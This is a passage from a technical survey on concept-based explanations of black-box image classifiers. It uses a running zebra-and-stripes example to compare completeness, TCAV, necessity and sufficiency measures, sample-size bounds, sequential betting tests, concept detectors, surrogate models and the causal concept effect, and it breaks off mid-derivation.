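Their best evidence that such differences matter is that correcting them slightly improved CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class. For ten classes, the predicted images contained too many irrelevant concepts such as "head" and "torso", so they subtracted a small amount of 13 such concepts from the phrases' vectors. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.680 to 0.704. They chose the amount to subtract by trial and error on the training data. When they learned it from one example per class instead, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.4%.

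### Completeness

Another approach is to measure how well the model's output can be predicted from the concept alone. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) define such a score for a set of concepts in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They train a small network to convert concept values back into the activations of a hidden layer, run the rest of the original network on those activations, and measure the accuracy of its predictions. Then they subtract the accuracy of random prediction and rescale, so that useless concepts score 0 and concepts that recover the model's full accuracy score 1.

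The procedure needs the network's interior. For a single binary concept and a model with two outputs, however, Feng and colleagues show that the accuracy term depends only on outputs, provided the aim is to recover the model's predictions rather than the true labels:

$$S = \frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = -1,\, 1} \big|E[f(x) \mid c(x)=\ell]\big| \cdot P(c(x)=\ell) .$$

$S$ is the accuracy of guessing the model's more common prediction in each group, striped and unstriped. In the example, that guess is "not zebra" for both groups, which is right for 110 striped images and 790 unstriped ones, so $S = 0.90$. Since the guess is the same for both groups, knowing which images have stripes doesn't improve the accuracy, and the teapot would also score 0.90.

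The formula omits the subtraction of a baseline accuracy in Yeh and colleagues' definition, but restoring it helps only if the baseline is right. The rescaled score is 0.80 with a coin toss as the baseline and 0 with the best constant answer. The 0 at least makes it obvious that this kind of accuracy can't detect the association. Kůr and colleagues measure incompleteness by the smallest possible root-mean-square error in predicting the outputs from the concepts. This measure does detect the association in the table, with outputs coded 0 and 1. The best constant guess, 0.10, has an error of 0.30, while guessing 0.45 for striped images and 0.0125 for the rest reduces the error to 0.24. In their own setting, where the concepts come from the network's hidden layer, they prove that the error is at most the error in reconstructing that layer from the concepts, multiplied by a bound on how fast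 the output can change with the layer.

Completeness is more useful for sets of concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept occurs independently with probability one half. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so the completeness of that set is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. If there are at least two concepts, the conditional contrast and every measure in the previous subsection give exactly zero for each concept on its own, although the concepts together determine the output.

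### Does TCAV measure necessity?

Feng and colleagues base their link between TCAV and necessity on a theorem that covers only a narrow case.

It concerns the last layer of a network. Write $e(x)$ for the layer's activations, scaled to length 1, $w$ for the direction of the class and $v$ for the direction of the concept, both also of length 1. The network predicts "zebra" if $w \cdot e(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and the amount of stripe in an image is $c(x) = v \cdot e(x)$. The directional derivative is then $w \cdot v$ for every image. The original TCAV score, the share of images with a positive derivative, could only be 0 or 1 here, so the theorem uses the average derivative instead. It holds that with enough labelled examples this average is probably within $\varepsilon$ of the class-conditioned measure, provided that

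$$\theta \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8} .$$

The proof works because the threshold is so high that $e(x)$ nearly equals $w$ for every predicted zebra, which makes $v \cdot e(x)$ nearly equal to $v \cdot w$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold must be at least 0.99875, so the network predicts "zebra" only when the activations point within about three degrees of the class direction. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a large tolerance on a scale from −1 to 1, they must still point within about 14 degrees of it.

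With a lower threshold, the class-conditioned measure can be high even when the average derivative is 0. The derivative is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to the class's. If the activations of every predicted zebra also lie halfway between the two directions, then $w \cdot e(x)$ and $c(x)$ are both about 0.71, and all these images count as zebras at a threshold of 0.5. The class-conditioned measure is then 0.71, although the concept doesn't affect the score at all. Dry grass could behave like this if zebras always stood in it and the network ignored it. TCAV is therefore better understood as a measure of sensitivity, and the class-conditioned measure as one of co-occurrence.

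### Frequencies and causes

Frequencies alone can't show that removing the stripes would prevent the prediction or that adding them would produce it, though the words "necessary" and "sufficient" suggest this. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) set out this difference in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. Their probability of sufficiency is the chance of the output given the factor, and the probability of necessity is the chance of the factor given the output. In the example, these are 0.45 and 0.90. They give the same information as Feng and colleagues' two conditional measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Watson and colleagues compare them to the precision and recall of a rule that guesses "zebra" whenever it finds stripes.

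"If striped, then zebra" is logically equivalent to "if not zebra, then not striped", but the corresponding frequencies can differ. The classifier predicts "zebra" for 45% of striped images, while 88% of the images it doesn't classify as zebras lack stripes. Two auditors could therefore use the same table and report different scores, one that stripes are 45% sufficient and the other that they are 88% sufficient.

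For causes, Watson and colleagues turn to definitions by Judea Pearl. Write $f_{\text{plain}}$ for the output after someone removes the stripes from an image and $f_{\text{striped}}$ for the output after someone adds them. Then

$$\text{necessity} = P(f_{\text{plain}} = -1 \mid \text{striped}, f = 1), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(f_{\text{striped}} = 1 \mid \text{not striped}, f = -1) .$$

Necessity in this sense measures how many of the 90 striped images that the classifier labels as zebras would lose that label without their stripes. Sufficiency concerns the 790 images that have no stripes and that the classifier doesn't label as zebras.

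The table is not enough to answer either question. A classifier might respond only to dry grass, which happens to be in the background of exactly the 100 images it labels as zebras. Removing or adding stripes would never change its output, so both causal probabilities would be 0. A classifier that depended on stripes in all 90 images could have the same table, and therefore the same value for every measure discussed so far.

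Watson and colleagues nevertheless reject a claim by Galhotra and colleagues that non-causal uses of the two words are "incorrect and misleading". They argue that one formula can serve both purposes if the user chooses the right data. Pearl's necessity, for example, is calculated on altered inputs, as the chance that an image gets the other output once the factor is removed. The auditor could calculate it by erasing the stripes from the 90 images and counting how many the model no longer labels "zebra". This seems sensible as long as she reports which inputs she used. If changing one concept would also change others, as it might in data about people, she also needs a causal model of the concepts. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) applies these probabilities using such a model.

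Recent papers have made the terminology more confusing. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines sufficiency and necessity through interventions on the inputs of a fixed model. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which covers time-series models, uses "probability of sufficiency" for the chance that the chosen stretches of a series preserve the prediction on their own, given that the prediction changes without them. Watson and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity.

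The distinction also matters in practice. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested features that language models cited as reasons for their own answers, and ranked three per answer by each criterion. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 when the task was to recommend an advisor, and from 0.38 to 0.87 when it was to monitor prompts.

### Minimal sets of concepts

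Testing one concept at a time can miss a cause that has a substitute. Suppose a zebra's stripes and its mane are each enough for the prediction. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but removing both changes the prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. In both cases, "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. In the example, stripes alone and the mane alone are abductive explanations, and the two together are a contrastive one.

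The number of combinations doubles with every concept on the list. To avoid trying them all, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model's output away from its original prediction. They can then check whether a set is sufficient by running the model once with everything outside the set erased. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it fails for Yeh and colleagues' odd-number model, where restoring one concept always flips the output.

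The experiments tested three classifiers (CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19) on images of everyday objects and animals and on satellite images. A few short sets of concepts explained the predictions for a large majority of the images. "Harbour", for example, was sufficient for some correctly recognised ships, which suggests that the model used the setting as well as the ship.

The auditor can't run this method because it splits the model into an encoder and a final part, erases concepts from the encoder's activations and feeds the altered activations to the final part. She could imitate it by editing concepts out of photographs, but ten concepts would require up to 1,024 versions of each photograph. And unless she could remove the stripes and the mane independently, it would be hard to tell which one caused a change in output.

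### How many inputs are enough

All these scores are estimates from a limited number of inputs. *Hoeffding's bound* limits the error without any assumption about how the outputs are distributed. For $n$ independent outputs between 0 and 1, the chance that their mean differs from the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} .$$

To keep this chance below 5% for an error of 0.05, the auditor needs $n \ge \ln(40)/0.005$, or about 738 inputs, to estimate one mean. A conditional contrast needs two means, so by the same bound the auditor needs about 1,476 inputs in each set to keep the error in their difference within 0.05.

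The concept sets in earlier work are much smaller. With the 50 photographs that Tokas and colleagues retrieve for a concept, the bound guarantees a mean only to within 0.19. In the zebra example, the estimated share of "zebra" predictions from 200 striped images is 45%, give or take about ten percentage points, so even the sign of the concept-conditioned measure is uncertain. The bound covers the worst case, so outputs that vary little need fewer inputs than it indicates.

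Feng and colleagues also use the bound, but leave out the factor of 2 that covers errors in both directions. Their proof of the TCAV theorem also needs four times as many examples as the theorem states, because it limits the sampling error to half of $\varepsilon$.

Using more inputs reduces only the error due to chance. If the "striped" photographs are mostly pictures of fabric, a score computed from ten thousand of them will be very precise, but it will mostly reflect how the model responds to fabric rather than to stripes.

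### Testing by betting

The auditor also has to fix $n$ in advance to use the bound. She may prefer to stop querying as soon as the result is clear, but testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) illustrates the problem with a clinical trial whose result is inconclusive after 100 participants and significant when checked again later. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, offer tests of concept importance that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results.

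Write $Y$ for the model's output for a class, $Z_j$ for the amount of concept $j$ in an input, and $Z_{-j}$ for the amounts of all the other concepts on the user's list. Each test tries to reject one of three null hypotheses:

- *Global*: $Y$ is independent of $Z_j$. Across the population, the zebra score is unrelated to stripes.
- *Global conditional*: $Y$ is independent of $Z_j$ given $Z_{-j}$. For someone who already knows the other concepts, stripes add no information about the score.
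- *Local conditional*: for one photograph and a chosen set of its concepts, random inputs that match it on those concepts produce the same distribution of scores as random inputs that match it on stripes as well.

For the classifier that responds to dry grass, a global test would eventually reject its null hypothesis, because stripes and "zebra" occur together. If "dry grass" were on the list of concepts, the global conditional null would be true, so the conditional test should rarely reject it.

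To test a null hypothesis, the method plays a betting game against it. The bettor starts with wealth $K_0 = 1$, and each round changes it to

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t) ,$$

where $v_t$ is the fraction she stakes and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero whatever happened before, so she can't expect to get richer. The test rejects as soon as $K_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If she staked half her wealth every time and the payoff were always 0.4, her wealth would grow by 20% a round and pass 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1 it would take 62.

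The wealth in such a game is an *e-value*, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, Markov's inequality implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more at any one time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality extends this bound to the whole sequence, so the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is also at most 5%. Checking the wealth early therefore doesn't raise the chance of a false positive above 5%.

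To compute the payoff in the global test, the bettor takes two photographs, each with its zebra score and amount of stripe, and swaps the amounts of stripe between them. If scores and stripes are unrelated, the swapped pairs are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. A function fitted to the earlier rounds measures how typical each pair is of the real data, and the payoff is positive when the real pairs are more typical than the swapped ones. The conditional test also replaces the amount of stripe, but draws the replacement from its distribution given the other concepts. The local test compares the model's outputs on the two kinds of matching inputs.

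These draws are the difficult part because they require an accurate estimate of how stripes depend on the other concepts. If the auditor's estimate is wrong, the game is unfair and the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Teneggi and Sulam keep the lists to about 20 concepts so that they can estimate the distributions directly from data.

They also read the amount of each concept from the model's internal representation, which the auditor can't see. For both global tests, she could use scores from a concept detector or human labels instead. Their local test feeds sampled representations into the last part of the model, so she would have to sample whole photographs. That is feasible for yes-or-no concepts, since she can pick photographs at random from those that match on the chosen labels.

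With many concepts, some will look important by chance. Teneggi and Sulam therefore raise the wealth needed for a rejection. For 20 concepts, the first rejection needs a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third 133 and so on, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. They rank concepts by how soon each reaches its threshold. This order is informative but doesn't measure effect size, because a concept that is rare or hard to detect will also take longer. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee about the rejection times.

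The researchers tried the tests on eight vision-language models. For each of ten animal species, they tested 20 attributes, half typical of the species and half absent. The ten highest-ranked attributes matched the typical ones with an average F1 score of 0.65 for the global test and 0.57 for the conditional test. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which fits a linear classifier to the concept values, scored 0.53. Picking ten attributes at random would score 0.5, so the global test is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. It also found most concepts important, so a single rejection is not very informative. The local test did much better on photographs of birds, scoring 0.88 to 0.93, although the concepts there came from human annotations. In both cases, the researchers scored the tests against the attributes the animal has, but a model needn't use all of them.

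Their experiment with coloured digits avoids that difficulty because they built the data themselves. They trained a network to count the digits of each kind in a grid, with over 99% accuracy. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, but not blue twos or purple sevens. The global test correctly ranked blue twos and purple sevens last. The conditional test needed more data, and with 100 samples it still ranked blue twos above green fives. In the local test, which looks at individual images, green fives were important for the predicted number of red threes whenever an orange three was present, while a heatmap highlighted only the red threes.

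Teneggi and Sulam take this as a sign that heatmaps can mislead, but the heatmap may well have been right. A network that counts so accurately probably uses the red threes themselves, and the green fives help predict its answer only because the researchers made the two counts depend on each other. Erasing the green fives from a picture and running the network again would show whether they affect its answer, but none of the three tests does this.

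## Selecting inputs with a detector that scores concept presence

All the scores in the previous section require knowing which photographs are striped. An auditor with unlabelled photographs must first identify the striped ones, usually with a concept detector. She scores every photograph, keeps those with high scores and draws a comparison set from the rest, so any mistakes the detector makes affect the concept score.

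### Four kinds of detector

*Human labels* are the standard for judging the other detectors, but they are expensive. CUB, a set of bird photographs often used to test concept methods, has about 11,800 images, each labeled for 112 yes-or-no concepts, which comes to more than 1.3 million labels.

A *trained concept classifier* learns from a small labelled set and then labels the rest. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) trained a linear classifier for each concept on 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They trained it on embeddings, the vectors a network computes from an image, taken from the network they wanted to explain. The auditor could instead use any network whose embeddings she can read.

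The main danger is that the labelled images look different from the pool. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) tested the effect of such a difference on Elements, a synthetic collection of coloured and textured shapes. Concept classifiers trained on abstract patterns were 98% accurate on such patterns but only 77% accurate on the shapes. A warning sign that requires no concept labels from the pool is how easily another classifier can tell the labelled images from the pool. In the paper's experiments, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the concept classifiers' errors on the new images.

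*Similarity to a text prompt* requires no labelled examples at all. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns an image $x$ into a vector $E_I(x)$ and a phrase $t$, such as "a photo of something striped", into a vector $E_T(t)$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x) = \frac{E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_I(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t) \rVert} .$$

The auditor can test a new concept by typing a new phrase. However, the score has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent". Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veils that help dermatologists recognise melanoma.

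*Yes-or-no questions*, such as "Is anything in this picture striped?", work with models that can answer questions about an image. The answer serves as a label, and asking the question in several ways gives a rough score. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, also place Grounding DINO in this group. It searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around each match, so the user can discard doubtful matches.

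### Thresholds, top K and the comparison set

To turn scores into a set, the auditor can keep every photograph above a threshold or keep the K highest, as Tokas and colleagues do with their top 50. A top-K rule can include photographs that lack the concept. If only 30 photographs in the pool have stripes, at least 20 of the top 50 won't, however good the detector is. A threshold avoids this, but the same cosine may indicate a clear match for one phrase and a poor match for another. The auditor can set a threshold for each concept by looking at a few dozen photographs with different scores and noting the score below which the concept no longer appears.

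For the comparison set, she could take photographs below the threshold or a random sample of the whole pool. The choice changes the result even with a perfect detector. In the previous section's example, the classifier predicted "zebra" for 45% of the 200 striped images, 1.25% of the 800 others, and 10% of all 1,000. The contrast is 0.44 against images without stripes and 0.35 against a random sample, because a fifth of that sample is striped. She could also take the photographs with the lowest scores, which are the least likely to contain missed stripes. But these may be unusual in other ways. If most of them show empty sky, the contrast would partly measure the effect of having an animal in the picture.

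### How detector errors shrink the contrast

Suppose a share $a$ of the selected set and a share $b$ of the comparison set truly have the concept. Write $\mu_1$ for the classifier's mean output on inputs with the concept and $\mu_0$ for its mean on inputs without it, so that the true contrast is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the classifier's output, the striped photographs in each set have mean $\mu_1$ and the others have mean $\mu_0$. The measured contrast is then

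$$[a\mu_1 + (1-a)\mu_0] - [b\mu_1 + (1-b)\mu_0] = (a-b)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) .$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.2$ and a true contrast of 0.5, the auditor measures $(0.9 - 0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.35$. A detector that does no better than chance gives $a = b$ and a measured contrast of zero, however strongly the concept affects the classifier. Random errors can therefore hide a real effect but can't create a false one. They also make it hard to rank concepts, since a concept with a weak effect and a good detector may score higher than one with a strong effect and a poor detector.

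The auditor can correct for this by labelling a random sample from each set by hand, estimating $a$ and $b$, and dividing the measured contrast by $a - b$. The division also magnifies the sampling error. With $a - b = 0.7$, a margin of error of 0.05 becomes about 0.07, so she needs roughly twice as many inputs to match the precision a perfect detector would give.

### How well models label concepts

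Feng and colleagues tested automatic labelling with BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, on the 64 concepts in a-Pascal. They wrote one question for each concept and had ChatGPT rephrase it ten ways, which gave 11 questions per concept and 704 per image. They counted a concept as present if the number of "yes" answers exceeded a threshold. A higher threshold raised accuracy but lowered recall, the share of true cases that the labels captured.

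These two figures don't show how well the labels would work for selection, because that also depends on how common the concept is. The last three columns below show what they would imply for a concept present in 10% of images, if BLIP-2 did as well on it as it did overall:

| "Yes" answers out of 11 | Accuracy | Recall | $a$ | $b$ | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
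| More than 3 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| More than 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Even with a majority vote, more than two thirds of the selected images would lack the concept, and the measured contrast would be about a quarter of the true one. A detector that always output "no" would be 90% accurate on a concept that appears in 10% of images. Feng and colleagues conclude that image captioners can label concepts reliably, but an accuracy of 0.81 is weak support for that when most concepts are rare.

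How well newer detectors label concepts depends on the task. Debole and colleagues compared concept labels from vision-language models with expert labels on three image collections. The two sets of labels could differ noticeably, even when experts had written the concept descriptions.

For selection, missed cases matter less than false positives. Suppose one image in ten has the concept, and a detector finds only 60% of these images, but 90% of its positive labels are correct. The images it misses would make up just over 4% of the comparison set, and the auditor would still measure about 86% of the true contrast.

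A detector can also be perfect for one concept and poor for another in the same collection. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" without error on the synthetic shapes they used but struggled to detect other concepts, which they attribute to its training on natural images. Larger vision-language models may well do better. But label quality depends on both the task and the concept, so an auditor should check any detector on her own pool, whatever its published accuracy.

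A few human labels can improve an automatic detector considerably. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a vision-language model may label individual images badly but still place similar images close together in its embedding space. They had experts label a small share of the images, then used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to extend those labels to nearby images. With labels for as little as 1% of the data (100 photographs in a pool of 10,000), this gave more accurate concepts than the vision-language model alone. The auditor could use this method because it needs the detector's embeddings but not the black-box model's. The uncertainty estimates would also help her choose which images to label next.

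### Errors that follow the model's own cues

The formula for $a - b$ fails when the detector's mistakes are related to the classifier's output. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water. Suppose the auditor uses this detector to test whether boats affect the score for "duck". The classifier ignores boats, but gives an average duck score of 0.9 to photographs with water and 0.1 to the rest. Half of the photographs in her pool show water, and boats appear in 20% of the photographs with water and 20% of those without.

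The true contrast for boats is zero, but the measured contrast is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ because the detector selects every photograph with water. Both sets contain boats in the same proportion, so the earlier formula would give a measured contrast of zero. The auditor can find the problem with hand labels by also comparing outputs among photographs that have no boat. Those the detector selected average 0.9, and those it rejected average 0.1. If the detector's errors were unrelated to the output, the two means would be equal.

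The prompt that Feng and colleagues used may encourage such errors because it names the object in the image, as in "Does the zebra in the picture have stripes?" A model could answer "yes" from general knowledge of zebras even if the photograph showed only an ear. The label would then partly reflect the class, and stripes would appear more closely tied to "zebra" than they are. The auditor can avoid this by leaving the class out of the question.

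Training a concept classifier on a detector's labels can average out random errors but not systematic ones. When Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the true labels in Elements and trained on the result, the learned concept predictions were still 98% accurate. When they trained on CLIP's labels instead, accuracy fell to 56%. An auditor who believes her labels are noisy but not biased would therefore do better to train a classifier on them and use its predictions to select inputs. If she selected directly with labels of which 25% were randomly wrong, the contrast for a concept present in 20% of images would shrink to about a third of its true value.

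### When the clearest examples are untypical

Raising the threshold usually raises $a$, but it also changes which striped photographs are in the set. Detectors tend to give their highest scores to images where the concept is large, sharp and unobstructed, and the classifier may respond differently to these.

In the running example, the classifier labels 90 of the 200 striped images "zebra", or 45%. Suppose 40 of the 200 show a zebra side-on, filling the frame, and the classifier labels 36 of these "zebra". If the auditor keeps only the 40 images the detector scores highest, and they happen to be the side-on zebras, she would estimate that the classifier labels 90% of striped images "zebra". If the top 40 were close-ups of striped fabric instead, she might estimate 0%. Every image in either set has stripes, so $a = 1$ and correcting for detector errors wouldn't help.

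Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and recall at each threshold, but those measures can't reveal this kind of bias. The auditor could look for it by sampling photographs from several ranges of the detector's score, checking by hand which ones show stripes, and comparing the classifier's outputs on the striped photographs across ranges. If the outputs vary with the score, she should weight each range by the number of striped photographs it contains, or restrict her claim to clear examples. Even a representative sample of striped photographs represents only the pool it was drawn from.

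### Surrogates that predict the output from concepts

Detector scores also allow another kind of explanation. Instead of comparing two sets, the auditor can fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the black box, using scores $s_j(x)$ for many concepts at once:

$$f(x) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j s_j(x) .$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the output rises with concept $j$ when the other scores stay the same. For the classifier that responds only to dry grass, a surrogate with accurate scores for both concepts could therefore attribute the effect to grass alone, whereas a conditional contrast would also attribute an effect to stripes.

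The best-known relative of this idea is the *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*, which inserts a layer of named concepts into a finished network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues convert a network's embedding of an image into one number per concept, then train a sparse linear classifier on these numbers. With eight concepts for skin lesions, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a malignant lesion ranks above a benign one) was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 0.701 to 0.520 with 170 labelled concepts. A larger set of concepts from CLIP's text encoder raised it to 0.600. Adding a second predictor that used the full embedding raised it to 0.691, but the concepts don't explain that predictor's contribution.

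The auditor can't use this method because it requires the network's embeddings. The linear classifier also learns from the true classes rather than the original network's outputs, so its coefficients describe a new classifier that may make different mistakes.

Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, fit their surrogate to the black box's own scores and need nothing else from it. They tested it on online purchases, with concepts that fraud analysts use. Analysts labelled a small sample, and models trained on that sample supplied approximate labels for the rest. One part of the surrogate predicts the probability $\hat c_j(x)$ of each concept. Another part assigns weights $\alpha_j(x)$ that add up to 1, and the imitated fraud score is

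$$\hat f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\, \hat c_j(x) .$$

Fidelity here is 1 minus the mean absolute difference between the real and imitated scores. It was 91.4% when the black box was LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, and 97.1% when it was a neural network. Surrogates without concepts reached 93.3% and 98.4%, so including concepts lowered fidelity by less than 2 percentage points. The concept predictions were only moderately good, with an average area under the ROC curve of 76% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%.

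High fidelity doesn't show that the black box relies on the concepts, however, because the weights depend on the whole input. Suppose there were two concepts and the surrogate always predicted 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The imitated score would equal $\alpha_2(x)$, which can be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1. The surrogate could then copy the black box perfectly even though its concept predictions carried no information. In one version, Bento and colleagues trained the concept part first and then left it unchanged. This protects the meaning of the concepts, but the weights can still depend on other cues.

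Their successor method, *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), has a similar weakness in one of its two versions. It arranges the concepts in a causal graph, so that a suspicious device, for instance, can affect the fraud score both directly and through other concepts. On CUB, where the black box had to recognise warblers, the version with fixed weights had a fidelity of 94.3%. The version with weights that vary by image reached 98.8%, compared with 96.3% for a surrogate without concepts. But its weights also depend on the black box's score for that image, which is what the explainer is supposed to predict. The 94.3% is therefore more informative, although concept accuracy was only about 75% in both versions.

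Fixed weights don't fully solve the problem, because graded concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts in a post-hoc bottleneck with random directions in the embedding space. With enough random directions, the classifier became nearly as accurate as one without a bottleneck, and bottlenecks with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. They prove that if the embeddings lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random projections can be enough to reconstruct them exactly. The final classifier can then use all the information in the embedding, and the concept names don't explain its predictions.

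An experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues on Elements shows how well this can hide bad concepts. Bottlenecks trained on labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all classified the shapes with 99% to 100% accuracy. When the researchers applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, accuracy fell to 54%, 78% and 4%, respectively. Guessing among the 36 classes would give about 3%. The trained classifiers had evidently learned to use the concept scores as a code for the classes.

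Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, found the same kind of failure in real photographs. They reproduced the post-hoc bottleneck on CUB and checked whether the concept that contributed most to each prediction was in the picture. It was present in 55% of correctly classified images and 49% of all images. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. They suggest that this happens partly because some concepts usually occur together.

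Reading concepts from a network that was not trained to predict them is difficult. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that explaining a finished network in this way requires high concept accuracy. The concept values they recovered from an ordinary network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a network trained to predict concepts.

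An auditor who wants a surrogate should give it yes-or-no labels and fixed weights, which leave little room for a hidden code, and compare its errors with those of a constant prediction and of a surrogate with the same number of random labels. If the black box scored nearly every transaction between 0.1 and 0.2, a constant prediction of 0.15 would have at least 95% fidelity on those transactions without explaining anything.

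### Necessity and sufficiency in *Cause and Effect*

In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) use a concept detector to score how necessary and how sufficient a concept is for a class. They run the detector and the model on unlabelled inputs representative of those the model is likely to receive, then look for counterexamples. An image that the model labels "zebra" but in which the detector finds no stripes is evidence against stripes being necessary, while a striped image that the model does not label "zebra" is evidence against their being sufficient. Two further scores test whether the concept and the class exclude each other and whether at least one of them is always present.

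For necessity, let $TP$ be the number of images with both the concept and the class, $TN$ the number with neither, and $F$ the number of counterexamples. The score combines two ratios:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+F}, \qquad R = \frac{TN}{TN+F}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

These counts depend on a threshold because the detector and the model both give graded outputs. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili compute $F_1$ for thresholds from 0 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve. With yes-or-no outputs, the curve is flat and the area equals $F_1$. For the auditor's 1,000 images, necessity is 0.94, from $P = 90/100$ and $R = 790/800$. Sufficiency is 0.59, from $P = 90/200$ and $R = 790/900$. These last two ratios are the 45% and 88% that two auditors could have reported as the sufficiency of stripes. Combining them into one score removes the ambiguity, but the score can't be read as a frequency.

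One test of the scores used networks that had learned to distinguish dogs from cats in captioned pictures. When the training captions were always correct, the caption "dog" had a necessity of 98% for the class "dog". When the captions were random words, all four scores were small. The method also did better than TCAV's directional derivatives on the caption "cat", which never appeared on a picture of a dog in training. The derivatives for the class "dog" were positive on every test image, wrongly suggesting that the caption "cat" supported that class, while the score for mutual exclusion was close to 1.

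The scores only count how often the concept and the prediction occur together. If every dog in the test set had the caption "dog", the caption could get a high necessity score even for a network that ignored captions. For the comparison with TCAV, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili used images of both animals with each caption, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the caption from that of the animal. The causal evidence therefore comes from the choice of test images rather than from the formula.

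Their concept classifier takes the activations of one of the network's hidden layers as input. It has the same structure as the rest of the network from that layer on, and its training starts from the network's own weights. They argue that if such a classifier can't detect a concept at that layer, the network can't be using it there. The auditor could compute the same four scores with an outside detector, because the formulas need only one concept score and one model output per image. But she could no longer make that argument, because if her detector failed to find stripes, that would only show a limitation of the detector.

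## Generating inputs that express a chosen concept

A detector can only find striped things in images that already exist. If every striped animal in the auditor's pool stands in dry grass, she can't find one on snow by changing the detector's threshold. With a concept generator, she can create that image, or two versions of one scene that differ only in the stripes.

The generator must include the concept on request and otherwise leave it out. Everything else in the image should stay the same, or something other than the concept could have changed the classifier's output. The images must also be realistic enough for the classifier's scores to be informative. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, illustrate the problem of unrealistic inputs with a loan applicant who learns that he would have got the loan with a negative number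 of late payments. Realism can conflict with keeping everything else fixed. For example, removing only a zebra's stripes produces an animal that doesn't exist, and the classifier's score for it may be a poor guide to how the classifier behaves on real animals.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues base the causal concept effect (CaCE) on a simple model of how images arise. The concepts $C_0, \dots, C_k$, such as stripes, dry grass and daylight, are each present (1) or absent (0). A function $h$ draws them together from random noise $\epsilon_C$, so they can be correlated. A second function $g$ turns them into an image $x$, with further noise $\epsilon_x$ for everything the concepts leave open:

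$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad x = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_x) .$$

To intervene on stripes, replace the drawn value of $C_0$ with 1 or 0 and leave the other concepts as they are. Both terms of the causal concept effect then average over the same values of the other concepts and the same noise, so their difference equals an average over pairs:

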